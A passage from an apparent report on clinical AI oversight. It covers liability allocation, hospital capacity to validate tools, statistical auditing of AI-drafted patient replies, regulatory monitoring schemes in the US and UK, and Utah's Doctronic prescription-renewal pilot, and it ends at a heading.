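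Small providers may not get such terms. CHAI's presentation lists limited negotiating power with vendors among the problems of community health centres, along with small compliance teams and staff turnover. The playbooks include sample AI addendums from two large health systems, Mercy and Kaiser Permanente, which a small clinic could copy, but a vendor can still refuse a clinic the terms it granted Kaiser. Standard national terms would help more, and the NHS, as a very large buyer, is better placed to insist on them than most American clinics.

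A contract between a manufacturer and a hospital also doesn't directly help an injured patient, who isn't a party to it. The commission therefore recommends that the health department bring the relevant organisations together to make sure patients can get redress when care falls below a reasonable standard, but it doesn't settle who would pay.

Patient Safety Learning's account of the National AI Commission's research describes a strong consensus that accountability should not rest with a single person or institution. In *Our response to the National Commission recommendations*, HSSIB, the body that investigates patient safety in England, supports shared responsibility with clear lines of accountability. It also wants staff to have easy ways to raise concerns. According to the minutes of one commission meeting, commissioners agreed that unclear liability was a significant barrier to adopting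 AI.

The commission also proposes an "AI readiness" toolbox that hospitals can use to judge whether they can deploy a particular product safely. Hospitals would share their risk controls and in return see what others had done. Those that could demonstrate readiness might get products early, through staged authorisation. The toolbox seems useful for learning but weak as a test. A hospital's assessment of its own readiness could be as uninformative as a manufacturer's self-declared risk class, especially if a good score brings early access.

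### When a clinician signs a wrong output

Suppose the doctor who checked the dizzy patient's dose had been in a hurry and accepted the draft, and the patient had then fainted and broken a hip. Only the doctor's name would be on the message, but three things would have contributed to the injury. The software had used an outdated entry, the clinic had left too little time for review, and the doctor had not opened the link.

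One view is that the doctor is responsible because the doctor signed. Jesse Ehrenfeld of the American Medical Association told Law360 that principles from the Federation of State Medical Boards, which represents the bodies that license US doctors, would make the physician solely liable for harm from AI tools. Ehrenfeld objected that this creates a new duty for physicians. Glenn Cohen, a Harvard professor of health law, was surprised by the emphasis on physicians. Cohen suggested that hospitals that buy or introduce AI poorly should bear some of the liability, and also pointed to developers.

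Ehrenfeld instead proposes holding responsible whoever is best placed to mitigate the harm. In the example, the manufacturer could have made the software look for the latest dose, unless the clinic's own record system was sending it old data. The clinic could have allowed more time. The doctor could have opened the link, but only if there was time to do so for every draft. This test is fairer than holding whoever signed responsible, but it takes more work to apply, because somebody has to find out where the old dose came from, and the evidence may be on the manufacturer's servers.

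The AMA set out a fuller version in late October 2026. Vaidya (2026) reports in *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* that this version gives physicians, developers and healthcare organisations distinct responsibilities. The AMA argues that physicians shouldn't have to be the safeguard against patient harm from AI when much of its development and deployment is outside their control.

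Bettelheim and Owens (2026), in *Docs want legal shield from AI errors*, report that the AMA called in November for federal and state laws to protect physicians from liability when an AI product injures a patient even though the physician used it as intended. AI companies would have to carry adequate liability insurance and disclose their products' limitations and performance data. The AMA also wants any hospital, insurer or vendor that requires the use of a particular product to be responsible if the product's errors cause harm.

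The AMA's best argument concerns mistakes a physician can't see. A recommendation may look plausible but rest on incomplete laboratory results or an outdated diagnosis, and the physician may have no way to check its inputs. Triage software may misjudge how ill a patient is without the attending physician knowing. It would be unreasonable to blame a physician for failing to correct an output that never reached them.

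The argument is less clear for outputs that the doctor did see. The proposed protection depends on the doctor using the tool "as intended", and manufacturers write the statement of intended use. If a manufacturer stated that the doctor must independently verify every output, a doctor who missed an error would arguably not have used the tool as intended and would lose the protection. Planted-error trials suggest that this would happen to many careful doctors. A law could avoid this by making the protection depend on whether a reasonable doctor would have caught the error in the time the hospital allowed. Measured catch rates would then be useful evidence in court, which might make some hospitals reluctant to measure them.

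A contract can change who pays after a court has assigned blame. *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* (Bruce, 2026) reports that the AMA's framework also targets vendor indemnification clauses, in which one party promises to cover the other's losses. Suppose a court awards the patient $1 million and assigns 50% of the blame to the developer, 30% to the hospital and 20% to the doctor. If the hospital has agreed to indemnify the developer, it pays the developer's $500,000 as well as its own $300,000. The developer then pays nothing, even though it was best placed to prevent the error. A doctor who owns a small practice that signed such a clause could end up paying the whole $1 million.

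Clauses that leave the final decision to the doctor can also shift liability away from the developer. Bettelheim and Owens describe a wrongful death case in Alabama over a tool that screened for heart abnormalities. The developer avoided liability because its licence agreement left final medical decisions to doctors. That ruling doesn't settle the question for other states, and Martin Hilbert of the University of California, Davis, told them that courts are increasingly holding AI companies responsible for what their systems do. Still, the case shows that vendors can also benefit from the principle that AI should support clinicians and not replace them. Doctors' associations want the final decision because it protects their judgement, and a vendor may be happy to leave it to them because liability can come with it.

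Vendors have conflicting interests in shifting liability to users. A single vendor gains from an indemnity clause in its own contracts, but the industry as a whole loses if doctors are afraid to use AI. Ehrenfeld told TechNation that it is easy to see why a developer would want users to carry all the liability, but that many companies and trade associations think this would "kill the market" because people would be reluctant to buy or use the products.

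Hospitals have mixed interests too. They want vendors to pay for faulty software, but they also decide how much time reviewers get, and the AMA's proposal would make them responsible for products they require doctors to use. A hospital could respond by calling a tool optional while setting productivity targets that nobody can meet without it, so the rule would need to treat such a tool as required.

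The AMA's plan protects doctors, but an injured patient mainly needs someone who can pay compensation. If legislators protected doctors first and left vendors' contracts alone, a patient in a case like Alabama's might recover nothing from either the doctor or the vendor. The insurance requirement is therefore essential to the proposal, especially for products from startups with few assets.

The European Union has gone further in making manufacturers liable. Its new Product Liability Directive, which member states must put into national law by 9 December 2026, treats software as a product. An injured patient has to show that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the manufacturer was negligent. Proving that a language model was defective may still be difficult when it gives a good answer to nearly everyone else.

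### Whether hospitals have the capacity

Many hospitals may object that they lack the staff for this. The evidence usually cited is an analysis by Nong and colleagues (2025) in *Health Affairs*, which used the American Hospital Association's 2023 survey of hospital IT. Among US hospitals using AI or other predictive models, 61% had checked them for accuracy on their own data and only 44% had checked them for bias. Hospitals with higher operating margins, those in a larger system and those that built their own models were more likely to have done these checks.

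More recent figures are higher. The federal health IT office's analysis of the 2024 survey found that about four in five hospitals using predictive AI had evaluated it for accuracy and about three-quarters for bias. The two analyses may have counted hospitals differently, so some of the rise could be due to method. Both rely on hospitals' own answers, and a "yes" could mean a careful study or a quick check. The surveys also covered predictive models, so they provide little information about checks on scribes, drafting tools or agents.

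According to CHAI's presentation, 72% of health systems are using or piloting AI, but fewer than 30% have a formal governance framework. The presentation gives no source for either number. These figures look worse than the surveys' results but don't necessarily contradict them, because a hospital can check a model's accuracy without a formal framework.

Small hospitals have difficulty checking a tool's accuracy partly because they see too few cases. If a sepsis score catches 80% of cases, a hospital needs about 60 patients with sepsis to confirm that figure to within 10 percentage points. A large hospital might see that many in a month, but one with two cases a month would need two and a half years, and the vendor will probably have changed the model by then.

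Checking for bias takes far longer. To measure the catch rate equally well in a group that makes up a tenth of the patients, the hospital needs about 600 cases in total, which would take 25 years at two a month. This may be one reason fewer hospitals check for bias than for accuracy. It also means some hospitals that report a bias check probably had too few patients to detect anything but a very large difference.

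A small hospital can't validate a model by itself, and guidance that expects it to do so will mostly produce paperwork. But it can pool its data with similar hospitals, and CHAI suggests exploring shared services with peers. Joint Commission and CHAI also allow hospitals to use existing quality and safety teams and to get some monitoring from vendors. Vendors have the most data but also a reason to present it favourably, so a group of hospitals would be wise to choose the test cases itself.

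Even a hospital with 20 beds can list its AI tools, name a person who may switch each one off, and time how long a proper review takes. It can also show its doctors a few drafts with planted errors, because it controls how many to plant and doesn't have to wait for errors to occur. Pooled data can't replace these steps, since they depend on the hospital's own staff and on who is on duty when an alert goes off.

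## How review cycles work after deployment

A hospital that tests its doctors with planted errors has to repeat its checks, because the results may no longer hold a few months later. Staff leave, the vendor may replace the model, and *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* points out that even an unmodified model can drift. In a full review cycle, the hospital logs what the tool produced and what people did with it, then has someone independent judge a sample. It compares the result with a limit it set beforehand, acts on the result, reports it, and checks again after any update.

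The clinic that uses software to draft replies to patients can serve as the example. Suppose it sends 5,000 of these replies a month.

### Logging, sampling and judging

For each reply, the log should include the draft, the version the patient received, the reviewer's action, how long the reviewer had the draft open, and the software version. Without the software version, the clinic can't tell whether a run of wrong doses began with an update. *Artificial Intelligence in Gynecology and Obstetrics* recommends a similar record, including the clinician's interpretation when the output materially affects care. Its stated aim is "reconstructability" rather than defensive paperwork, meaning that someone can later work out what happened.

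The clinic then draws a random sample from all the replies it sent, including those that reviewers accepted unchanged, because these can contain errors the reviewers missed. Auditing only complaints and rejected drafts finds more errors per hour of work, but it gives a poor estimate of how common errors are. The clinic can do both audits if it counts the errors from each separately. For a sepsis score, the sample also has to include patients who never triggered an alert.

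A clinician who didn't handle the message should judge the software's draft and the sent reply separately against the patient's record, ideally without knowing which is which. Judging only the sent reply would show how many errors reach patients, but not whether the software or the reviewer was at fault.

The reviewer's version is not a reliable standard for judging the AI either. *Generating Real-World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* (Poursoltan, Boussina and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which AI models extracted quality measures from hospital records. Nearly half of the disagreements between the AI and the people doing the same job turned out to be human errors. Counting every disagreement as an AI error would have almost doubled the AI's apparent error rate.

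Auditors make mistakes too, and the physicians who rated visits at Penda Health's clinics often disagreed. A second auditor should review at least every suspected serious error. A language model could screen all 5,000 replies and pass the suspicious ones to a person. Poursoltan and colleagues accept AI judges as a supplement to manual review. People still have to read a random sample to find out what the screening model misses.

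### What a clean audit proves

Suppose the auditors read 250 replies and find no serious error, which the clinic defines as one that could plausibly injure a patient. The true rate of serious errors could still be above zero. If that rate is *p*, the chance that *n* randomly chosen replies are all free of serious errors is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for *p* gives roughly 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. The auditors can therefore be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3/*n*.

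If an audit of 250 cases finds no serious errors, the upper bound on the serious-error rate is 1.2%. At that rate, the clinic would send 60 replies with a serious error every month. Lowering the bound to 0.1%, or five such replies a month, takes 3,000 cases with no serious errors. At six minutes per case, auditing 3,000 replies takes 300 hours, compared with 25 hours for 250.

The clinic could audit 3,000 replies in a year by checking 250 a month. But it can combine the months only if the error rate stayed about the same. If the vendor replaced the model in July, the clean cases from January to June are weak evidence about the new model, and the count has to start again. If the tool changed every three months, the clinic would never accumulate more than 750 cases for one version, which gives an upper bound of 0.4% on the error rate.

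The bound also assumes that the sample is random and that errors occur independently. But software errors often come in batches, for instance when an outage stops the latest drug lists from loading for two days. If the auditors take all 250 replies from one week, they could miss the whole batch, so it is better to spread the sample over the month.

The least realistic assumption is that auditors recognise every serious error. If they recognise only 60%, the bound for 250 clean cases rises from 1.2% to 2%. The clinic can test its auditors the same way it tests its reviewers, by including some replies with known errors.

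A review that finds no errors overall can also miss a problem in a small group. If 25 of the 250 sampled replies went to patients who need an interpreter, the upper bound on the error rate for those patients is about 12%. A clinic concerned about these patients has to sample more of the replies sent to them, then weight the results so that the extra replies don't distort the overall rate.

### Why override rates need an audit

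Override rates are much cheaper than audits, since the software can count them automatically. But Poursoltan and colleagues warn that few edits may mean either that the model is accurate or that reviewers aren't looking hard enough. An invented example for 1,000 drafts shows the problem. It assumes that reviewers override only drafts that are wrong:

| Month | Wrong drafts | Overrides | Errors that reach patients |
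|---|---|---|---|
| January | 50 | 30 | 20 |
| June, if the software improved | 20 | 12 | 8 |
| June, if reviewers stopped looking | 50 | 12 | 38 |

In both June scenarios, the override rate falls from 3% to 1.2%. The number of errors that reach patients falls by more than half if the software has improved, but nearly doubles if the reviewers have stopped checking. A manager who saw only the override rate might take either case as an improvement. An audit of 250 sent replies would find about two errors in the first case and nine or ten in the second, which is usually enough to tell them apart.

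The rate may also fall because the clinic has started getting easier messages or because a new screen has made it slower to reject a draft. A rise is just as ambiguous, since it could follow a bad update or a good training course. Still, a sudden change in either direction is a reason to bring the next audit forward.

Every other measure has a blind spot too:

| Measure | What it can show | What it can't show |
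|---|---|---|
| Review time | Whether the reviewer had long enough to read the output | Whether the reviewer read it |
| Planted errors | How often reviewers catch errors | How often the tool makes them |
| Incident reports | Failures that nobody thought to look for | How common they are |
| Match between predictions and outcomes | Whether the predictions still come true | Why they stopped coming true |
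| Random audit | How many errors reach patients | Very rare errors, unless the sample is huge |

The audit and the planted errors work best together. If 3% of drafts are wrong, a sample of 250 contains only seven or eight wrong drafts, too few to measure the reviewers' catch rate. Planted errors can measure that rate within weeks, but only a random audit shows how often the software's drafts are wrong.

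### When accuracy falls because the tool works

Successful treatment can make a predictive tool look inaccurate. Suppose a sepsis score flags 100 patients, 30 of whom would become seriously ill without early treatment. Nurses respond to the alerts, and 15 of the 30 recover before becoming seriously ill. Because the score helped those 15 patients, the hospital records serious illness in only 15 of the 100 it flagged, and the score appears half as good as it was in testing.

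Poursoltan and colleagues explain that this can look like drift even if the algorithm hasn't deteriorated. A hospital that mistook this for drift and restricted the score would take away the alerts that helped those 15 patients. If it retrained the model on the new data without allowing for the treatment, the model could learn that patients like them are at low risk and stop flagging them.

To find out whether the alerts help, the hospital needs to compare patients whose nurses received them with similar patients whose nurses didn't. Poursoltan and colleagues prefer random assignment where it is practical. Otherwise, the hospital could introduce the alerts one ward at a time and compare the wards, or compare patients just above the alert threshold with those just below it. Patients who score 0.51 are probably about as ill as those who score 0.49, but only the higher score triggers an alert,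 so a clear difference in outcomes is likely due to the alert. This last comparison shows the effect only for patients near the threshold, and a small hospital may have too few of them to compare.

### What silent, in-the-loop and on-the-loop use reveal

The evidence a hospital can collect depends on how it uses the tool. In a silent deployment, nobody acts on the predictions, so treatment triggered by the tool can't distort the comparison between predictions and outcomes. The hospital can measure accuracy for different groups of patients and estimate how many alerts each threshold would produce, but it can't learn whether staff would respond to the alerts or whether patients would benefit.

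When clinicians review a system's output, the hospital can log what they edit, accept and reject, and how long they take. If doctors keep rewriting the same kind of paragraph, the developer can fix how the system writes it. Poursoltan and colleagues add that close agreement between a risk score and clinicians' actions may reflect appropriate trust or over-reliance, and the log alone can't show which.

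With a human on the loop, the hospital has no record of what a reviewer would have changed before the tool acted. It has to check which cases the tool passed to a person, which ones it should have passed on but didn't, and how quickly staff corrected its mistakes. Poursoltan and colleagues ask whether staff detect errors "while corrective action remains possible". If a pharmacist finds a wrong prescription renewal the same day, the clinic may be able to stop it before the patient collects the drug, whereas a monthly audit would find the error too late for that patient.

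Poursoltan and colleagues note that these arrangements don't have to follow a fixed order. A hospital could therefore go back to silent use for each update. The new version would run unseen on the same messages as the old one for a few weeks, and auditors would compare the drafts. This avoids experimenting on patients, but requires extra computing and a vendor willing to run two versions at once.

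### Acting on the result

Before anyone sees the data, the clinic should decide what result would make it act. Otherwise, people who like the tool will find reasons to excuse a bad result, such as three serious errors.

Suppose a clinic's staff make a serious error in 0.2% of the replies they write without software, and the clinic accepts the same rate with it. The clinic decides to restrict the tool whenever a monthly audit of 250 replies finds two or more serious errors. If the true rate is 0.2%, this rule will be triggered by chance in about 9% of months, or roughly once a year. If the rate has risen to 1%, the rule will be triggered in about 71% of months, so the clinic will probably notice within two months. Restricting the tool after a single error would catch the problem sooner, but it would cause a false alarm in about 39% of months, and staff would soon stop taking the rule seriously.

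The clinic's next step depends on where the fault lies. If the drafts have got worse, it can correct the data the software uses, limit the software to simpler messages, or ask the vendor to retrain the model. If the drafts are as good as before but more errors are getting through, retraining would waste money, and the reviewers probably need more time. A fault that affects every output, such as drug lists that have stopped updating, justifies suspending the tool the same day without waiting for an audit.

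Retraining is the slowest remedy, and it produces a new version that needs its own check. *Artificial Intelligence in Gynecology and Obstetrics* calls for validating a tool again after any material update and, if the tool is high-risk, having a plan ready for returning to the previous version. That plan may not work for software that runs on the vendor's servers, because the vendor may have retired the old version. A hospital would do well to specify in its contract how long the old version will stay available.

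Individual clinicians can't run this process. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* notes that an endoscopist can't modify system updates or independently detect a shift in the data. It assigns update validation to developers and monitoring to healthcare organisations.

### What the Joint Commission and CHAI specify

In their responsible-use guidance, the Joint Commission and CHAI tell hospitals to monitor AI tools according to risk. A hospital should first assess how close a tool is to decisions about patients and what could go wrong if it performed badly. It should check tools that inform or drive clinical decisions "more often", but need only check administrative and documentation tools "periodically". The guidance sets no fixed interval for either group.

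There is a good argument for leaving the review interval open, because a large hospital's sepsis score may produce more alerts in a week than a small hospital's does in six months. A monthly check would therefore cover very different numbers of alerts at the two hospitals. But "periodically" could mean every five years. A better guideline would ask each hospital to write down its own interval, perhaps as a number of outputs rather than months, and to explain what error rate a check of that size could detect.

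Putting documentation tools in the lighter-review group is also questionable, because an AI scribe's mistake can mislead the next doctor who prescribes. Some scribes belong with the clinical tools under the guidance's own criterion of what could go wrong.

The guidance recognises that scheduled reviews aren't enough. It calls for vendors and hospitals to keep each other informed, so that a change to the model can prompt an unplanned check. Its list of monitoring tasks includes testing the tool regularly, comparing its outputs with known values, keeping its data up to date and building a dashboard. None of these tasks measures how well people review the outputs, so a hospital could complete them all and still not know whether a fall in its override rate was an improvement.

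The Joint Commission and CHAI also want hospitals to treat harm or a near miss involving AI like any other patient safety event. Staff would record it internally. The hospital would then share the details, without identifying itself or the patient, with an independent organisation that can pass the lessons on. That organisation could be a Patient Safety Organization, which the US government lists to receive confidential reports from healthcare providers. The FDA also has its own reporting channels for regulated devices. CHAI was planning its own registry when the guidance came out.

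Sharing reports can reveal patterns that no single hospital would see. Confidentiality should make hospitals more willing to admit mistakes, but it prevents patients from checking whether their own hospital has had problems.

Voluntary reports can't show how common an error is, because nobody knows how many cases went unreported. They also include only errors that somebody noticed. A doctor who accepts a wrong draft without spotting the mistake won't report it, so automation bias makes errors both more likely to reach patients and less likely to be reported. A hospital may therefore have no reports because its tool is excellent or because its staff trust the tool too much to notice its errors.

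### Changes agreed in advance

Medical device law has traditionally required a manufacturer to go back to the regulator before making a significant change. For AI that may improve several times a year, this would delay useful updates or discourage companies from making them. To avoid this, the FDA uses predetermined change control plans, which let a manufacturer get future changes approved together with the device. Congress gave the agency explicit authority for these plans in 2022, and the FDA issued its final guidance on them for AI-enabled software in December 2024.

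A plan has three parts. The manufacturer describes the specific changes it expects to make. It then sets out how it will develop, test and release them, including the results a new version must achieve. Finally, it assesses the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how it will control the risks. For example, the plan for a stroke tool might allow the manufacturer to retrain it on images from a new type of scanner and release the new version without another submission, provided that version still finds at least 90% of the bleeds in a fixed set of test scans. A change outside the plan, such as using the tool on children for the first time, would normally need a new review.

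A change plan is a sensible compromise because the manufacturer commits to a pass mark before it knows the result. However, a new version can pass the manufacturer's test and still do worse at a particular hospital. It can also be more accurate overall but make different mistakes, which reviewers used to the old version may miss. The plan therefore doesn't replace the hospital's own check after an update.

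The plans also apply only to medical devices. In the United States, the antibiotic tool is not regulated as a device because doctors can review its reasoning. It therefore needs no change plan, and its developer can replace the model without asking the FDA. Hospitals that use such tools rely on their contracts to find out about updates.

### Lifecycle monitoring and the AI Airlock in the UK

The UK National Commission centred its proposals on monitoring devices throughout their lives. In the passage HTN quotes, the commission argues that AI products may change rapidly and "perform differently in different settings", depending on the data, workflows and people around them. If that is right, no test before approval can show how a tool will perform in every hospital.

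The MHRA had already been looking at the problem through its AI Airlock, a regulatory sandbox where the regulator and companies work through unsettled questions using real products. According to the MHRA's *AI Airlock* page, the programme began in spring 2024 with four products and added seven in a second phase, which finished in May 2026. The seven included tools for clinical note-taking, cancer diagnosis and detecting eye disease.

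According to Digital Health's *MHRA secures £3.6m to expand AI regulatory sandbox*, the pilot highlighted the need to monitor for over-reliance by users as well as changes in performance. Detecting over-reliance is harder for a manufacturer than measuring accuracy, because the evidence is in hospitals' records of what clinicians accepted and what later proved wrong, which the manufacturer can't see unless hospitals share them.

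MHRA's *AI Airlock Phase 2 Programme Report* concludes that controlled testing alone doesn't adequately represent performance in real use, and recommends designing the monitoring from the start. For the clinic, that would mean agreeing on the log, the sample size and the limit for serious errors before the software writes its first draft. A clinic that waits until something goes wrong may find that the software never saved the drafts. MHRA's *Advancing AI regulation in healthcare* (2026) also recommends clear guidance on predetermined change control plans, which the FDA also uses.

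The MHRA launched the Airlock's third phase on 6 October 2026, the day the government accepted the commission's recommendations. This phase focuses on monitoring devices after they reach the market, and the health department is funding it at £1.2 million a year until 2029. Companies other than device manufacturers can also apply, which could bring in firms that build monitoring software. However, the Airlock's reports aren't formal guidance, and 11 products are a small sample for designing rules for a whole market.

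The MHRA has committed to issue draft guidance on managing changes to AI devices by December 2026. Healthcare Today's *Government accepts doctor-led AI use in healthcare recommendations in full* (2026) reports that the agency wants to maintain safety while giving patients timely access to devices that adapt and improve. Hospitals need the final version to specify whether manufacturers must warn them before an update, and whether manufacturers must test new versions with the people who review the output.

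The *National AI Commission 3rd meeting public minutes*, from the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare, list healthcare providers' ability to monitor devices as one of four main topics. Commissioners also discussed giving professionals better feedback on the incidents they report. This seems worth doing even without new rules, because a nurse who reports faulty alerts and never hears back is unlikely to keep reporting them. England's safety investigator, HSSIB, is investigating the use of ambient voice technology in hospitals and has said that the patient safety implications aren't fully understood.

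### How far practice follows

Published accounts of clinical AI rarely describe review cycles after deployment. *AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight* (Yesil, 2026) summarises a review of 12 studies of clinical AI deployments. Nearly all the projects had involved doctors in development and initial testing, but none reported a formal mechanism for continuing clinician oversight after launch.

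Yesil's conclusion that human oversight "vanishes the moment the software goes live" is stronger than the finding supports. A hospital may carry out monitoring that the study doesn't mention. Researchers often publish soon after a launch, before a review cycle has produced any results, and a hospital's quality team has little reason to describe its routine work in a journal. Even if the 12 studies were a random sample, up to about a fifth of all similar studies could report a formal mechanism. The finding is still worrying, because other hospitals can't copy a review cycle that nobody has described.

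*AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems in Primary Care*, a systematic review of 11 studies, found only two that planned structured monitoring of adverse events in advance. Those two relied mainly on patients' reports or questionnaires rather than an active search for harm caused by the AI. None of the 11 studies reported how often clinicians agreed with the AI or overrode it. The review found no severe adverse events attributable to the tools in the three studies that reported on harms, but this is only mildly reassuring because studies are unlikely to find much harm without looking for it.

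The lack of monitoring matters more because hospitals can rarely rely on strong evidence from before approval. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, searched trial registries and journals for every AI device the FDA had authorised by 5 December 2025. Only 34 of the 1,357 devices were linked to a registered prospective trial, and three had been evaluated on outcomes such as deaths or readmissions. Some devices, such as software that sharpens an image, may not need such a trial. For most of the others, nobody will know whether patients benefit unless someone measures it after deployment.

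Some organisations go through much of the review cycle. *Translating Real-World Safety and Implementation Gaps* describes an NHS trust that studied disagreements between clinicians and AI while introducing fracture-detection software. The trust also made changes in small steps, testing each before the next. Staff from radiology, nursing, data science and other fields turned the recurring problems into a checklist for later AI projects, which the trust has since tried on chest and lung imaging. This early use within the same trust isn't independent validation, and a checklist completed before deployment can't replace audits afterwards.

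Penda Health went further in measuring whether its response worked, because it could compare clinicians who saw the red alerts with colleagues who didn't. Few hospitals will have such a comparison group for routine monitoring, but many could create a temporary one by introducing each change on half of their wards first.

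## When AI acts without case-by-case approval

A monthly audit can find errors that reviewers missed. If nobody reviews an output before it takes effect, the audit is one of the few human checks left. *Agentic Safety and Guardrails* gives messaging a patient and changing a medication list as examples of what an agent might do without that review. It also says that most academic medical centres designed their governance for AI that only advises. Committees used to asking whether an output is accurate now also have to ask what the agent may change and how staff would undo those changes.

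Reviewing a case after the AI has acted is usually worth less than reviewing it beforehand, because some of the harm may already have happened. To value a later review, the clinic can multiply the earlier p × d × H by the share of the harm that is still preventable. In the earlier example, reviewing an output with a 2% chance of error saved £6 on average. If half the harm is still preventable the next day, the saving falls to £3. If only a tenth is preventable after a month, it falls to 60p, which is less than the £2 the review costs.

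Late review does little harm when the error is in an appointment reminder, which is easy to correct, but a patient may have taken the wrong blood thinner for three weeks before anyone reviews the decision. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* therefore argues that oversight matters most before an action that is irreversible or has serious consequences.

*Clinical Artificial Intelligence Agents in Nephrology* would let agents monitor laboratory values and identify missing tests automatically, a form of delegation that is easy to defend. Jia, Evans and colleagues (2025), in *The case for delegated AI autonomy for Human AI teaming in healthcare*, go further and propose that AI decide some patients' cases alone and support clinicians with the rest. They cite earlier work in which a similar split improved sensitivity by 2.6% and specificity by 1.0% compared with unaided radiologists. For the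 cases AI decides alone, their proposal abandons the principle that AI should support clinicians.

### Written limits, evidence and withdrawal

Liu and Liu, whose scale runs from information (A0) to adaptive management (A4), propose two documents for actions a system takes by itself. The first is an "automation scope of practice", which records what the system may do and under what conditions. Suppose a clinic wants its agent to renew amlodipine, a common blood pressure drug, without a doctor's signature. The scope might allow renewals at the same dose, for up to 90 days, for adults with a blood pressure reading from the past six months. It might also require a working link to the laboratory and a doctor on call.

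The second document is an "autonomy safety case", which bases the system's authority on evidence from that deployment and describes the remaining risks. A vendor's results from another clinic wouldn't be enough. The clinic might present 3,000 renewals that its own doctors had checked without finding a serious error, which by the 3/*n* rule puts the true rate below about 0.1%. At 100 renewals a month, that would take two and a half years, so a small clinic would have to accept a weaker case or continue to have a doctor sign each renewal.

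Liu and Liu also want controls for withholding, downgrading or suspending actions when the conditions that support them fail. The clinic's agent might withhold a renewal from a patient with no recent blood pressure reading. If the laboratory link went down, the clinic could downgrade the agent so that a doctor had to sign every order again. If an update made the agent choose wrong doses, the clinic would suspend it. Downgrading keeps the service running only if doctors still have time to sign orders. A clinic that cut their hours when it delegated the work may have to suspend the agent instead.

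They are also concerned about systems that interact. For example, an AI scribe might put an old dose in the record, and a renewal agent might then treat it as correct. Each tool could have passed its own test, and no person would have seen the dose before the agent used it.

Liu and Liu illustrate how to classify an action by applying their scheme to documented systems and hypothetical scenarios. They state that this doesn't establish that the systems are reliable or that delegated action is safe. The documents also change what the clinician decides. A doctor who helps write the scope has authority over a type of case, while the agent makes the decision about each patient. Clinicians can still be responsible for care under this arrangement, but they don't make the final decision every time.

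### The AMA's framework for agents

The AMA published a governance framework for AI agents in October 2026. Its basic principle, as Vaidya (2026) reports in *AMA releases governance framework for agentic AI in healthcare*, is that agents performing clinical functions must have supporting evidence and keep performing well. The framework's four questions cover what an agent may do, in which situations, and who is accountable for its actions. They overlap heavily with Liu and Liu's scope of practice and safety case. Vaidya adds that an agent's wrong decision could seriously harm a patient before a clinician can intervene, which is a reason to settle the questions before deployment.

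The AMA's principle seems to accept that agents will perform some clinical functions. Two months earlier, the AMA and the Digital Medicine Society had published a framework on physicians' role. Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026) reports that the AMA still insisted that humans must stay in the loop and can't be replaced. These positions are compatible if the AMA is defending physicians' place in medicine rather than their approval of every task. The August framework does expect individual tasks to change as technology advances. But when an agent renews a prescription, the patient might reasonably ask which physician was in the loop.

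### Staged authorisation in the UK

The UK National Commission has proposed staged authorisation, under which a new model would start under close supervision and have to qualify for fuller permission. The MHRA compares this to the L-plates that learner drivers display in Britain. The commission hopes the approach will give UK patients access to promising models before anyone else.

According to HTN, one route would be to partner with healthcare providers that can show they are ready for AI. These providers would add risk controls and gather evidence to support full authorisation. For an AI that renews prescriptions, for example, a hospital might start with ten drugs, have a pharmacist check every renewal, and follow up with patients after a month. The regulator could then allow more drugs or less checking.

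The drawback is that the evidence would come from unusually capable hospitals. A model that is safe where pharmacists check every renewal might do much worse at a hospital with two pharmacy vacancies. Full authorisation would therefore need evidence from some ordinary hospitals too. Jennifer Dixon of the Health Foundation said the real test would be whether the NHS has the capacity and skills to implement and monitor AI safely.

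Staged authorisation leaves open whether AI will support clinicians or replace them. A tool authorised at the last stage could advise a doctor or act alone, and "close supervision" could mean approving every output or watching a dashboard. The government has so far committed only to exploring new pathways.

Doctors' representatives also want to know who pays when an AI model under staged authorisation causes harm. In Healthcare Management's *'L-plate' style staged authorisations recommended for AI healthcare*, Sarah Townley of Medical Protection, which defends doctors in negligence claims, regrets that the commission made no specific recommendations on updating product liability law.

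### Utah's agreement with Doctronic

Utah already runs a staged scheme. In 2024, its legislature created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy that can temporarily waive particular rules so that companies can test AI under supervision. Doctronic, which runs a health chatbot and sells video visits with doctors, applied to use its AI for prescription renewals. The contract is titled *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), but the parties signed it in October 2025, and the service started in January 2026. It runs for 12 months and can be extended once, by up to another 12.

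The AI may renew a 30-, 60- or 90-day supply of a drug that a licensed provider has already prescribed. It may not start a new treatment, change an existing one or handle controlled substances. The agreement lists 192 items, including common drugs for high blood pressure, diabetes, depression and asthma, contraceptives, and supplements such as vitamin E. They also include the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban, and flecainide, which treats abnormal heart rhythms.

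A patient proves their identity and uploads a photograph of the label or bottle. The software compares it with records from Surescripts, a prescription data network. The patient then answers questions about side effects, other drugs, allergies and recent changes in health. The software approves the renewal if it finds it appropriate. It must pass the case to a physician if it finds a newer prescription with a different dose, conflicting information or a complicated medical situation. Patients can ask for a physician at any point. Pharmacists can see that a renewal came from an AI and send it to a Doctronic physician.

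The state's public FAQ describes two phases, but the agreement splits the period after prior review into two, which makes three:

| Phase | Patients | Physician review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 250 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
| 2 | Next 1,000 | Every renewal, afterwards |
| 3 | All later patients | 5–10% of renewals each month, plus a quarterly analysis of escalated cases and an annual review |

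Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes the second phase as a review of a 10% sample of renewals, but under the agreement, physicians review all renewals in that phase.

Doctronic must report monthly on how many requests the AI accepted or refused and how often physicians agreed with it. It must also tell the office about complaints and any harm it learns of. The office can end the agreement at any time for any reason, which is a stronger power to withdraw authority than most hospitals have over their vendors. But the agreement doesn't specify how often physicians must agree with the AI, or what error rate it must achieve, before the next phase, so state officials can decide what counts as good enough after seeing the results.

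Utah's licensing division also agrees not to discipline a Doctronic clinician merely for being the named prescriber on an AI renewal, as long as the clinician had no direct contact with the patient or another provider. Patients can still sue, but the doctor's name on the prescription protects them much less than they might assume.

### The first results

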